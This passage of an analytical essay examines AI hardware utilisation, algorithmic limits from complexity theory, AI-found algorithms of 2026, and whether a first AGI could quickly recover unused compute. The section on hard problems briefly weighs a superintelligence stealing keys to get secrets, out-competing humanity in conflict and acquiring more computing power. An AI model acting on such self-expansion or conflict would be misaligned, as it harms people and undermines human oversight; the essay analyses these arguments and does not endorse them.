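Real systems often fall well short of the roofline. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, ran a 7-billion-parameter model for a single user on several chips. The H100 reached only 27 per cent of its memory bandwidth, while the much slower L4 reached 81 per cent. Chen attributes the difference to the time the computer's main processor takes to launch each small step of the calculation, which matters more when the steps are fast. Recording the launches once and replaying them made the H100 26 per cent faster.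 That still leaves it at about a third of its bandwidth, so launch delays can't be the whole explanation.

Operators can raise utilisation by serving many users at once, which is called batching. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for every user's next token. In the 70-billion-parameter example, each user adds two FLOPs per byte read, so a batch of about 148 users would reach the turning point if the chip read only the weights.

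But each conversation also needs a cache of intermediate results from its earlier tokens, which the chip must read at every step. If each cache takes half a gigabyte, an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory has room for the weights and 20 caches. The chip then reads 80 gigabytes per step, which takes 24 milliseconds. Serving 20 conversations at once raises its total output from 48 to about 840 tokens per second and its utilisation from 0.7 to 12 per cent, while each user gets 42 tokens per second instead of 48.

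Queues can delay users far more than this. Requests arrive irregularly, so the busier the servers are, the more often a new request has to wait. In Janapa Reddi's model of ten servers, when the servers are busy 80 per cent of the time, the slowest 1 per cent of requests take at least three times as long as the work itself. At 95 per cent, they take at least ten times as long. Real traffic comes in bursts, which makes the delays worse. A service that has to respond promptly must therefore leave some of its capacity idle.

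### Losses in large systems

Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. In a common arrangement, each chip works on its own share of the data, and then all of them add up their results before starting the next step. For *N* chips that each hold *M* bytes of results, a standard estimate of the time this takes is

time = 2 × ((*N* − 1)/*N*) × (*M* / link speed) + 2 × (*N* − 1) × delay per link

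With many chips, the first term is close to twice *M* divided by the link speed. For a model with 8 billion parameters and two-byte results, *M* is 16 gigabytes. The network between Beam's racks carries 50 gigabytes per second for each chip, so the exchange would take about 0.64 seconds. The links inside a rack are 18 times faster, so the same exchange would take about 0.04 seconds over them.

Engineers therefore try to keep the heaviest communication inside a rack, and to send results while the chips are calculating. But calculation and communication can interfere with each other. Reflection found that one routine occupied so many of each chip's processing units that it delayed communication. Replacing the routine cut the time per step by 10 per cent.

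Synchronisation makes every chip wait for the slowest one. Routine memory clean-up can cause delays if machines do it at different times, so Reflection's engineers made all the machines do it together every 50 steps. At Nvidia, Pedersen and colleagues traced one case of low utilisation to a debugging option left on by mistake, which added checks to every exchange between 256 chips. Utilisation rose 2.5-fold when the team turned it off.

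Failures become more frequent as a system grows, because the average time between them is one machine's average divided by the number of machines. Beam's main run needed 103 recoveries in about 20 days, or one every 4.7 hours. If each had come from a single faulty chip, each chip would have failed about once every 3.3 years on average. Training typically resumed within ten minutes but took another 50 to reach 95 per cent of full speed. Before the last fifth of the run, Reflection improved its detection of faulty hardware and changed how often the system saved its progress, among other fixes. Goodput rose from 73 to 92 per cent.

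Beam is also a mixture of experts, a type of sparse model. Much of its network consists of 256 "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. Such models can lose efficiency because chips reuse each weight less and some experts receive more tokens than others (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025, *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*). When different chips hold different experts, the chips with less work finish early and wait.

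*Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) reports a large loss even on a single H100. While the chip was handling prompts, its processing units were 73 to 97 per cent busy in the main matrix calculations of ordinary layers, but only 30 to 32 per cent busy in the expert layers of a sparse model.

Reinforcement learning also leaves chips waiting, because the model learns from the scores of many attempts at a set of tasks, and some attempts take much longer than others. In *TIDE*, Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2026) used four GPUs to train a model to write database queries. Of the attempts they timed, 99 per cent finished within 99 seconds, but the longest took 432. Across four combinations of task and hardware, chips sat idle for 13 to 30 per cent of the total GPU time. Chips that were still working wasted another 2.5 to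 10 per cent, because their batches shrank as attempts finished.

Other measurements are similar. In *TAILROLL* (2026), chips sat idle for 17 to 57 per cent of the time set aside for attempts, and in *BatchGen* (2026) the last few attempts took up 30 to 80 per cent of that time.

Jacob and colleagues recovered much of the loss by training on finished attempts while the others continued, and by moving the unfinished ones onto fewer chips. Training ran up to 1.36 times faster. For Beam, Reflection instead started new attempts before the old ones finished. The model then learns partly from attempts made by earlier versions of itself, which can make training unstable.

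### Measured figures

The table gives MFU for training runs and fleets of chips.

| Measurement | MFU | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Beam, main run, steady | 21% | Steps at full speed |
| Beam, main run, average | 18% | All steps, including slow ones after restarts |
| Beam, later training with a 32,000-token context | 13.7% | Median |
| Beam, later training with a 512,000-token context | 7.7% | Median |
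| Nvidia's internal clusters | about 20% | Two-week average for training jobs that report MFU |
| 608 jobs by one Nvidia research group | 25.1% | Mean of the figures the jobs reported, including some miscounts |
| xAI | about 11% | Figure from an internal memo, with no stated method |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because Reflection's formula omits the arithmetic that relates tokens to one another. That arithmetic was about 2 per cent of the total in Beam's main run, but its share grows with the length of the text, so the 7.7 per cent probably understates how much useful work the chips did.

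Pedersen and colleagues write that engineers consider 35 to 50 per cent healthy, so Nvidia's own clusters were well below the usual standard. The 11 per cent figure for xAI comes from The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, which reports that the company had around 500,000 Nvidia chips. A researcher at a rival firm called that figure appallingly low, but said that most of xAI's competitors struggle to exceed 40 per cent.

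MFU usually doesn't count chips that have no job to run. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites a study that found plenty of idle chips in clusters at the Chinese company Alibaba. Many were scattered across different machines, lacked suitable processors to go with them, or were reserved. Researchers also leave chips idle while they study their latest results and decide what to try next.

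### What better software can recover

Better software and management can recover much of the time that systems lose to restarts, poor scheduling, launch delays and simple mistakes. If Reflection had averaged 40 per cent utilisation over the whole of Beam's main run, instead of about 14, the same chips would have done almost three times as much useful work. Perfect utilisation would have yielded seven times as much. An AGI could therefore make worthwhile gains here, but getting a thousand times more out of a training cluster like Reflection's would also require better algorithms.

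The chip's design rules out part of that sevenfold gain. Software can't change the memory bandwidth, the speed of the links, or the size of the blocks in which the arithmetic units work. An H100 multiplies 16-bit matrices in blocks of 64 rows, and each user contributes one row when the model is generating text. With eight users, seven-eighths of each block is empty. Siavashi and colleagues found that retuning the software couldn't fix this and that the only remedy was to supply more rows, for instance by combining more users' requests.

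Power is another limit. Nvidia calculates the H100's rated speed from a clock speed of 1,830 megahertz. In a test by Pedersen and colleagues, the clock averaged only 1,352 megahertz during a long matrix multiplication, because the chip slows down to control its power use and temperature. At that speed, even a chip that did useful arithmetic in every cycle would reach only 74 per cent of its rating.

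Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025), in *Chopper*, trained a model on eight AMD chips and found that reduced clock speeds were the largest single source of lost performance, ahead of communication and launch delays. The chips ran faster when the program used memory more predictably, so software has some influence on this loss.

Programmers can also get around a hardware limit by changing the calculation. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 should cut the time spent reading weights to a quarter. When Chen tried this on an L4, one software package made the model 3.6 times faster, but two others made it only 1.4 and 1.05 times faster.

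### Why 100 per cent is the wrong target

MFU can rise without a system getting more done. During one large training run at Nvidia, engineers sometimes switched from a mixture of number formats to 16-bit numbers alone. The chips did about the same number of FLOPs per second, but MFU went up because the rated speed for 16-bit numbers is lower. A chip with an H100's memory and a seventh of its arithmetic speed would still serve the single user at 48 tokens per second, but its utilisation would be seven times as high.

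A wasteful algorithm can have very high utilization, as when Byrnes's laptop simulates a pocket calculator to multiply two numbers. Reflection could probably have raised Beam's MFU by using all 501 billion parameters for every token, because the work would have been more regular. But each token would have needed 21 times as much arithmetic, so even at double the MFU, the same chips would have taken more than ten times as long to process the same text. The model might have learned more from each token, but MFU doesn't measure that either.

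## What better algorithms can and cannot save

Better utilisation could make a training run like Reflection's at most about seven times faster, so much larger gains would have to come from better algorithms. Mathematicians have proved that some problems have no algorithm and that others have no fast one. Computer scientists had conjectured many further limits, but AI systems disproved several of these conjectures in autumn 2026.

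### Limits on every program

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. If such a program, H, existed, it could be used to write another program, D, that reads a program's text, uses H to predict whether that program stops when it reads its own text, and then does the opposite. When D reads its own text, it stops if H predicts it will run forever, and runs forever if H predicts it will stop. H is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

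This result also makes one ideal of intelligence impossible to build. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a method of prediction that considers every program whose output matches the data so far. Each program gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length, and the method combines the programs' predictions according to those weights. With enough data, it predicts almost as well as any method a computer could run. But a computer can't run Solomonoff's method, because that would require determining which programs will eventually produce more output and which will run forever without producing any. A real predictor has to leave out programs that are too long or too slow.

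These limits apply equally to people. Yampolskiy accepts that no amount of intelligence will solve an unsolvable problem, but points out that a system doesn't need to solve such problems to count as superintelligent.

Other theorems concern speed. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, implies, for example, that computers can solve some problems in about n³ steps but not in n², where n is the size of the input. It also implies that some problems take exponential time whatever the method. One is deciding who can force a win from a given position in chess on an n × n board. Ordinary chess programs still beat every human player, because they don't need to play perfectly on boards of every size.

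Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem of 1967 shows that some problems have no best program. For any program that solves such a problem, there is another that takes only about the logarithm of the time on all but a finite number of inputs. That program can be improved on by as much again, and so on without end. Blum's problems are artificial, and the theorem doesn't show how to find the faster programs. A real machine can also hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be the best it can run.

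The simplest limits come from having to read the input. A program that looks for the largest number in an unsorted list has to read every entry, because any entry it skips might be the largest. A quantum computer can search an unsorted list of n entries with about √n reads, but it can't do much better.

Quantum computers save far more on some problems with structure, such as finding the interval at which a sequence repeats. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that savings this large depend on such structure. In November 2026 Aaronson announced on his blog that an AI system from the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved their conjecture. The proof means that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the input than an ordinary computer. Quantum hardware would therefore not give an AGI a general exponential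 advantage of this kind, although many useful inputs are far from random.

### The conjectures that fell in 2026

Computer scientists can rarely prove that a practical problem is hard, so they rely on conjectures. The best known is that P does not equal NP. P is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, and NP is the set for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly.

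Many results rested on stronger conjectures. The theorist Lance Fortnow discussed several in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016). He wrote that nobody could be completely confident in them, but computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

One concerned 3-SAT, a problem about n variables that can each be true or false. The input is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to decide whether some assignment meets them all. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

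OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm takes about 2^(C × n log log n / √log n) steps, where C is a constant. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to make the hypothesis false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. An internal Claude model found the paper's core algorithm without human input, writing 14 million tokens. Writing that many tokens at the 48 tokens per second of the earlier single-user example would take about three and a half days.

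Many other problems had seemed hard partly because the hypothesis implied it, and Fortnow points out that they may still be. He adds that the algorithm does not help with the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities), because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

Two more conjectures had been disproved earlier that month. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. Textbook algorithms take about n² steps for the first and n³ for the second, and computer scientists widely believed that no algorithm could lower either exponent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) report in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* that Claude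 found a way to lower both, to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

Both problems can be solved by calculating selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices, which are tables of numbers. The usual fast methods calculate every entry. Claude modified Don Coppersmith's 1982 method to skip the steps needed only for unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed.

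Earlier proofs showed that any algorithm that only compares the lengths of paths needs n³ steps to solve all-pairs shortest paths. That limit doesn't apply to the new algorithm, which converts the problem into counting triangles in a network without lengths. A proven limit on one family of methods may therefore be weak evidence of what other methods can achieve.

Researchers had spent decades showing that many other problems were as hard as these two, by converting one problem into another. The same conversions now make many of those problems slightly easier, including one that biologists use to compare RNA structures. For other problems, researchers have lost the evidence of hardness but have not found a faster method. For instance, nobody knows whether a computer can find three points on a line among n points in time proportional to n raised to a power below 2.

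In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published notes he wrote two years earlier on why he believed the three hypotheses. His main evidence was that many people had tried and failed to beat the known algorithms, which he admitted was not mathematical evidence. Some improvement turned out to be possible, but those failures may still be reasonable evidence against a large one, because the exponent for 3SUM has fallen by only 0.0008. Gasarch suggests 1.5 as a new conjectured lower bound, "at least until AI" beats it.

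P versus NP is still open. In *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow describes OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems and writes that none of them brings P versus NP any closer to an answer.

### A floor for matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication matters more directly to AI, because it accounts for most of the arithmetic in today's language models. The textbook method takes about n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can be smaller matrices, so a program can apply his method again at every level. Doubling n then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, which lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81.

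By 2024 researchers had lowered the matrix multiplication exponent to 2.371339. According to Gasarch's history of the problem in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), Google DeepMind's AI-based optimiser lowered it to 2.371177 in August 2026. About two months later, OpenAI's AI lowered it to 2.25.

In November OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so nobody can lower it further. Many researchers had expected it to be 2. Maier (2026) outlines the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. A faster algorithm would let someone compress certain networks repeatedly until they were smaller than a separate theorem allows.

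The proof also shows that, for every n, multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. Two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices therefore need at least 500 million of these operations. The textbook method uses a trillion multiplications, so no method could reduce the count by more than a factor of 2,000.

This limit applies to multiplying arbitrary matrices exactly, so the theorem doesn't set a minimum for the computation that thinking requires. An AI system can use fewer or smaller matrices, or accept approximate answers. Beam, for example, already avoids most of the possible arithmetic by using only a few of its experts for each token.

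### From exponents to running times

Exponents describe how quickly the work grows with input size but leave out constant factors, so an algorithm with a lower exponent can still be slower on every input used in practice. The table shows what the new exponents would save if the constants were no larger than before.

| Problem | Earlier exponent | New exponent | Saving at a realistic size, before constants |
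|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | 2 | 1.9992 | 1.6% for a billion numbers |
| All-pairs shortest paths | 3 | 2.9995 | 0.7% for a million points |
| Matrix multiplication, against the textbook method | 3 | 2.25 | A factor of 1,000 for 10,000 × 10,000 matrices |
| Matrix multiplication, against the August 2026 record | 2.371177 | 2.25 | A factor of 3 for 10,000 × 10,000 matrices |

To halve the work for 3SUM, n would have to reach 2^1250, or about 10^376. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

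The constants are also much worse than before. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call theirs "enormous" and say the algorithms may be impractical in their current form. This is partly because the method needs extremely long, thin matrices. In its simplest version, the number of rows must be at least the number of columns to the eighteenth power, so a matrix with only four columns needs about 69 billion rows.

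The 3-SAT algorithm is even further from practical use. If the constant C were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would fall to half of n only when n reached 2^256. The actual threshold is far higher. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions in the list), which is more than any computer could store.

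An extreme case is a new way to multiply whole numbers. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks records for algorithm speed, lists its running time as n × (log n)^(1 − 1.6 × 10^-55), compared with a previous best of n × log n. In *What AI math is like*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) explains that the speed-up comes from processing a huge batch of calculations together, which very slightly reduces the computation each one needs.

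Researchers call algorithms like these "galactic", and people produce them as well as AI systems. For one version of the travelling salesman problem, a fast algorithm already guaranteed a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, and in 2020 three researchers reduced that figure by 1/10^36. László Babai's celebrated algorithm for telling whether two networks have the same structure doesn't compete with existing software, and according to *waves hazards and guesses* (2016), Babai predicts that his methods never will.

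Matrix multiplication could gain the most from better algorithms, but the factor of 1,000 would shrink on real hardware even if the algorithms' constant factors were small. At its rated speed, an H100 needs about 2 milliseconds to multiply two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices of 16-bit numbers by the textbook method. Reading both matrices from memory and writing the answer takes about 0.18 milliseconds, so even if the arithmetic took no time, the chip would finish only about 11 times faster.

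No practical implementation of these new algorithms seems to exist yet. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit version of the matrix method, but Maier expects no change to practical computing. Buterin considers most, but not all, of the recent AI-discovered algorithms galactic, meaning that they are faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the 3-SAT algorithm will ever beat the solvers engineers already use.

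These results give mixed support to the argument for fast progress. They show that AI can quickly find algorithms that experts had missed for decades, which supports premise 2. But they have not yet released any unused capacity, because a better exponent does not necessarily make a program faster. The yearly gains in AI training algorithms are a better guide to practical savings.

### Do hard problems cap superintelligence?

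Some sceptics argue that computational hardness would hold back even a superintelligence. The technologist Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, have both made arguments of this kind. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reconstructs the reasoning in more detail than either of them gave. In a shortened form, it goes like this:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are computationally hard.
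2. Anyone can solve hard tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards, and these stay small in the long run.

Therefore even very intelligent AI will have only small effects on the world.

Gwern rejects every premise. Premise 1 relies on theorems about finding exact answers in the worst case, but real tasks seldom require exact answers to worst-case problems. By 2007 computers had found a round trip through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Typical cases can also be much easier than the worst. Gwern cites a planning program that solved a satisfiability problem (a relative of 3-SAT) with almost 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds. Trying every assignment would have taken 2^(20 million) steps.

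Sometimes people can change the task instead. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow barcodes on the floor.

Finding a mathematical proof of limited length, for example, is one of the hardest problems in NP, and Myhrvold expected problems of this sort to keep people employed. In 2022 Fortnow thought that computers were a long way from even filling in the details of his own proofs. Less than five years later, AI systems were finding new proofs, although P versus NP was still open. OpenAI's system, however, solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it was given.

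One of OpenAI's October manuscripts proves the unique games conjecture, which implies that good approximations are sometimes as hard to find as exact answers. An example is finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set less than about twice the minimum size. But this is again a limit on guarantees, and a program may do much better on the networks found in practice.

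The sceptics' argument works best for cryptography. Cryptographers choose problems whose typical cases are hard, and an approximately correct key is useless. Fortnow asks what, apart from breaking codes, anyone could do with a proof that P equals NP that they can't already do by other means. But attackers can often avoid the hard problem, so a superintelligence that couldn't break a code might still get the secret. Gwern lists methods that America's National Security Agency has used, including stealing keys and planting bugs in computers on their way to the buyer.

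Against premise 3, Gwern points out that better software and more hardware can produce large differences between agents that face the same theoretical limits. How much extra hardware helps depends on the problem. If the work grows as n³, a thousand times more computing power allows inputs ten times as large. If it grows as 2^n, the same increase adds only ten items to the input, and a millionfold increase adds twenty. For a truly exponential problem, extra hardware is almost useless, so an AI would have to find an approximation, an easier case or a way to avoid the problem.

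Premise 4 fails most clearly in contests, where a small advantage can decide who gets everything. Gwern calculates that the best chess program of 2016 would have won about 94 per cent of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Smaller advantages also add up over many games. A player who wins 55 per cent of games, with no draws, would win a 101-game match about 84 per cent of the time. This reply matters more for conflict and competition between an AI and people than for a task such as developing a vaccine, where the obstacles may be chaos or missing data instead of a rival.

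Gwern also quotes Aaronson, who observed that if P does not equal NP, the limit might well apply to human brains as much as to computers. To defeat humanity, robots would only need better methods than ours, even if those methods were imperfect.

Naam's own version concerns self-improvement. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2 times as intelligent as that team, or about 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI itself. Gwern replies that the AI could at least copy itself, producing an equally intelligent successor. Naam also assumes a fixed amount of computing power, but a capable AI could acquire more. More fundamentally, the square law is a guess, and no theorem about computation shows how quickly the difficulty of designing a mind rises with its intelligence.

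## Why a first AGI would probably not use its hardware perfectly

The argument for fast progress depends on the first AGI leaving much of its hardware's capacity unused and then quickly recovering most of it. There are good reasons to expect a first AGI to be inefficient, but it is much harder to say how inefficient it would be or how soon anyone could make it efficient.

### The first method that works

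AI companies compete to reach each new level of ability first, and spending more on compute is usually the quickest way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Suppose better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A company would then reach AGI as soon as its growing compute met the falling requirement, and it would have little reason to wait for a more efficient method while its rivals caught up. Two years later, the same ability would need only a ninth of the compute. Unless algorithms had already stopped improving, the first AGI would use its hardware less efficiently than its successors.

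Developers of the largest models have made expensive mistakes before. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a formula for dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more training data. It favoured size too heavily, and DeepMind corrected it only in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction improved training efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute levels. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes suggests that the mistake lasted so long because it mattered little until models became huge, and because finding it took many large training runs.

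The first AGI could use its hardware inefficiently and still run on a small cluster. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes doubts that the first AGI will need nearly all of the world's biggest cluster. Researchers do far more tinkering on small clusters, so a startup or a university group might find a much better kind of algorithm and bring it to human level on the machines it already has. Its first version could still be very wasteful. In that case, the world would already contain thousands of times more hardware than this AGI used, which would make rapid growth easier.

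### What happened after earlier successes

When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it used hundreds of specialised chips to examine about 200 million positions a second. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires at grandmaster standard while examining fewer than 20,000 a second, a ten-thousandfold reduction in twelve years. The amount of computation fell by less, because a program that examines fewer positions can do more work on each. The phone's opponents were also weaker than Kasparov.

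Language models have followed a similar course. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes reports that nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, now matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after $73 of training, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, tuning for particular hardware 2.5, and better data 8. Excluding cheaper hardware, efficiency rose about 100-fold in seven years, nearly doubling each year.

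In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) made a simple matrix multiplication program about 60,000 times faster on the same machine. Lecture slides from FastCode, which publishes teaching material on fast software, give the steps for a similar test on two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices.

| Version | Seconds | Share of the machine's peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | 0.001% |
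| Java | 2,387 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 0.014% |
| C, with loops reordered and compiler optimisation on | 54.6 | 0.3% |
| The same, on all processors at once | 3.04 | 5.4% |
| With the work divided to suit the memory | 1.30 | 12.6% |
| With the chip's vector instructions, chosen by hand | 0.39 | 41.7% |

Every version does the same 137 billion FLOPs, so the whole speedup comes from better utilisation. Developers of large AI models already use tuned routines like the one in the last row. Beam's training ran at 21 per cent utilisation, so even a perfect program could have sped up its steady running by a factor of less than five. The example is a better guide to the software around an AI system, such as the scientific programs an AGI might run, because people often write such programs in Python and never tune them. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Leiserson and colleagues predicted that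 such gains would be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

### The best program is expensive to find

Even a developer who cared only about efficiency would struggle to find the best program. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, defined what "best" should mean here. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected value, but working out which action that is takes time. A chess program that calculated every line to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long and lose on the clock. Russell and Subramanian therefore compared whole programs instead of single actions:

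best program = the program *l*, among all those that machine *M* can run, with the highest *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*)

A machine has bounded optimality if no other program would give it a higher expected score *V* than the program it runs, over the set *E* of situations it will face.

The number of candidates is finite, but a PC with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian had not identified which of these programs plays the best chess.

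They did solve some simpler problems, in which a machine can run several procedures and must act on its best answer so far when time runs out. In one example, the procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 points. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. Running only the 7-second procedure, the most accurate one, scores 0.21 on average, because it finishes in time only 30% of the time. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one scores 0.25.

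Russell and Subramanian also simulated a letter-sorting machine that had 40 procedures to choose from. At the best rate of working, the best sequence of procedures did about 7 per cent better than the best single procedure on the same hardware. They proved that the machine can run its procedures in order of accuracy, which leaves about a trillion possible sequences. Their general method can find the best one in roughly a million steps.

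The parts of a language model affect one another, so a developer can't build the best system by picking the best version of each part. That shortcut works for procedures whose speed and accuracy stay the same whatever else the machine runs. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements, they got a model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. Developers therefore have to test combinations, which uses compute that could be doing other work.

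An AGI could still improve a great deal without finding the best program. Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on sufficiently complex problems, a machine some fixed number of times faster would let it do as well as any rival on the original machine. That number could be 1.1, which leaves almost nothing to gain, or 1,000, which means the program still wastes nearly all of its hardware. The theory therefore shows that the best program is not easy to find, but not how much capacity a real system would leave unused.

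### Efficiency competes with other aims

Some inefficiency comes from useful features, such as the ability to handle any deadline. Russell and Subramanian describe a program that does this by running a series of smaller programs, each designed for a deadline twice as long as the last. It always has a reasonable answer ready, but it needs a machine about four times as fast to be sure of matching a program designed for one known pattern of deadlines.

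An AGI would have to handle far more than unknown deadlines, while a narrow program can be very small. Byrnes estimates that a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play superhuman chess, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. An AGI could avoid some of the inefficiency of being general by writing narrow programs for its routine work, as people do.

Developers also want code they can change. The hand-tuned matrix routine depends on the instructions of a particular family of chips, while the Python version is short and runs almost anywhere. In a lecture on fast software, MIT teachers recall that programmers once had to plan around machines like the Apple II of 1977, which had 48 kilobytes of memory. Programmers with more memory can be careless. On a podcast from MIT CSAIL Alliances, Leiserson repeated a company's story about a new employee with a master's degree whose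 added feature made an existing system ten times slower.

AI may weaken this argument. If an AI system can tune a program in an hour, a company can keep a simple version for people to read and generate a new tuned version after every change. The company would still have to test each tuned version, and a mistake in code that runs on thousands of chips can cost more than the tuning saves.

### Have developers already removed the waste?

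Training is a powerful optimiser, but it can leave a model using its hardware inefficiently. It adjusts billions of parameters to reduce the model's errors, normally within a design that people have chosen. It does not remove a layer that the model could do without or rewrite the code that runs on the chips.

Developers do work on those things, because large training runs are so expensive. Reflection tested every proposed change to Beam's initial training on a series of increasingly large models. For each size, its engineers estimated how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the new result, and divided that by the compute the new method had used. They kept a change only if it reliably saved compute across the sizes without harming stability or later performance.

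Byrnes describes two schools of thought about how well such efforts work. One, which he loosely associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, holds that developers quickly get close to the best that their data and hardware allow. The other holds that improvements totalling orders of magnitude remain, and that finding them would take thousands of person-years. Byrnes leans towards the first. He estimates that better learning algorithms have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year, not counting the switch to the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and the Chinchilla correction.

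However, researchers are still finding substantial improvements to well-studied designs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that adding components called Canon layers to Meta's Llama design let an 8-billion-parameter model match the original's best score on a general knowledge test with about 30 per cent fewer training tokens. According to the paper, savings like this often shrink once someone tunes the original properly, but its comparison included a search for the original's best learning rate. Byrnes's tenfold estimate also covers only the improvements people have found, so it is weak evidence about how many remain.

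If developers remove most of the waste, premise 1 of the argument for fast progress fails, because little unused capacity would remain for an AGI to recover. Byrnes still expects a sudden takeoff. He thinks AGI will come from a new kind of algorithm, and that developers would get close to its limits so quickly that a very powerful version would soon follow a weak one. In his view, people would recover the unused capacity themselves on the way to superintelligence.

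### How fast algorithms improve

An AGI could also try to optimise itself, so it matters how quickly such work would produce gains. The usual evidence is how fast people have improved algorithms so far. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates how much less training compute a model needs each year to reach the same ability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) give other estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead measures the cost of running a model.

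| Source | Yearly gain | What improves |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | about 60-fold | Training compute needed to match an earlier model |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (80% range: 2 to 50) | Training compute, including the effect of better data |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4- to 5-fold | Training compute, based on two families of Llama models |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | about 3.5-fold | Training compute |
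| *The Price of Progress* | about 3-fold | Cost of running open models, after removing cheaper hardware |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | about 1.3-fold | The core learning algorithm only, since 2018 |

These figures differ partly because they measure different things and partly because the data are poor. Companies rarely publish their training compute, and few models are directly comparable. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release, with about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by an absurd factor of 5^12, or 244 million, in a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found that the rate of efficiency progress was the largest single source of uncertainty about whether a software-only intelligence explosion would occur.

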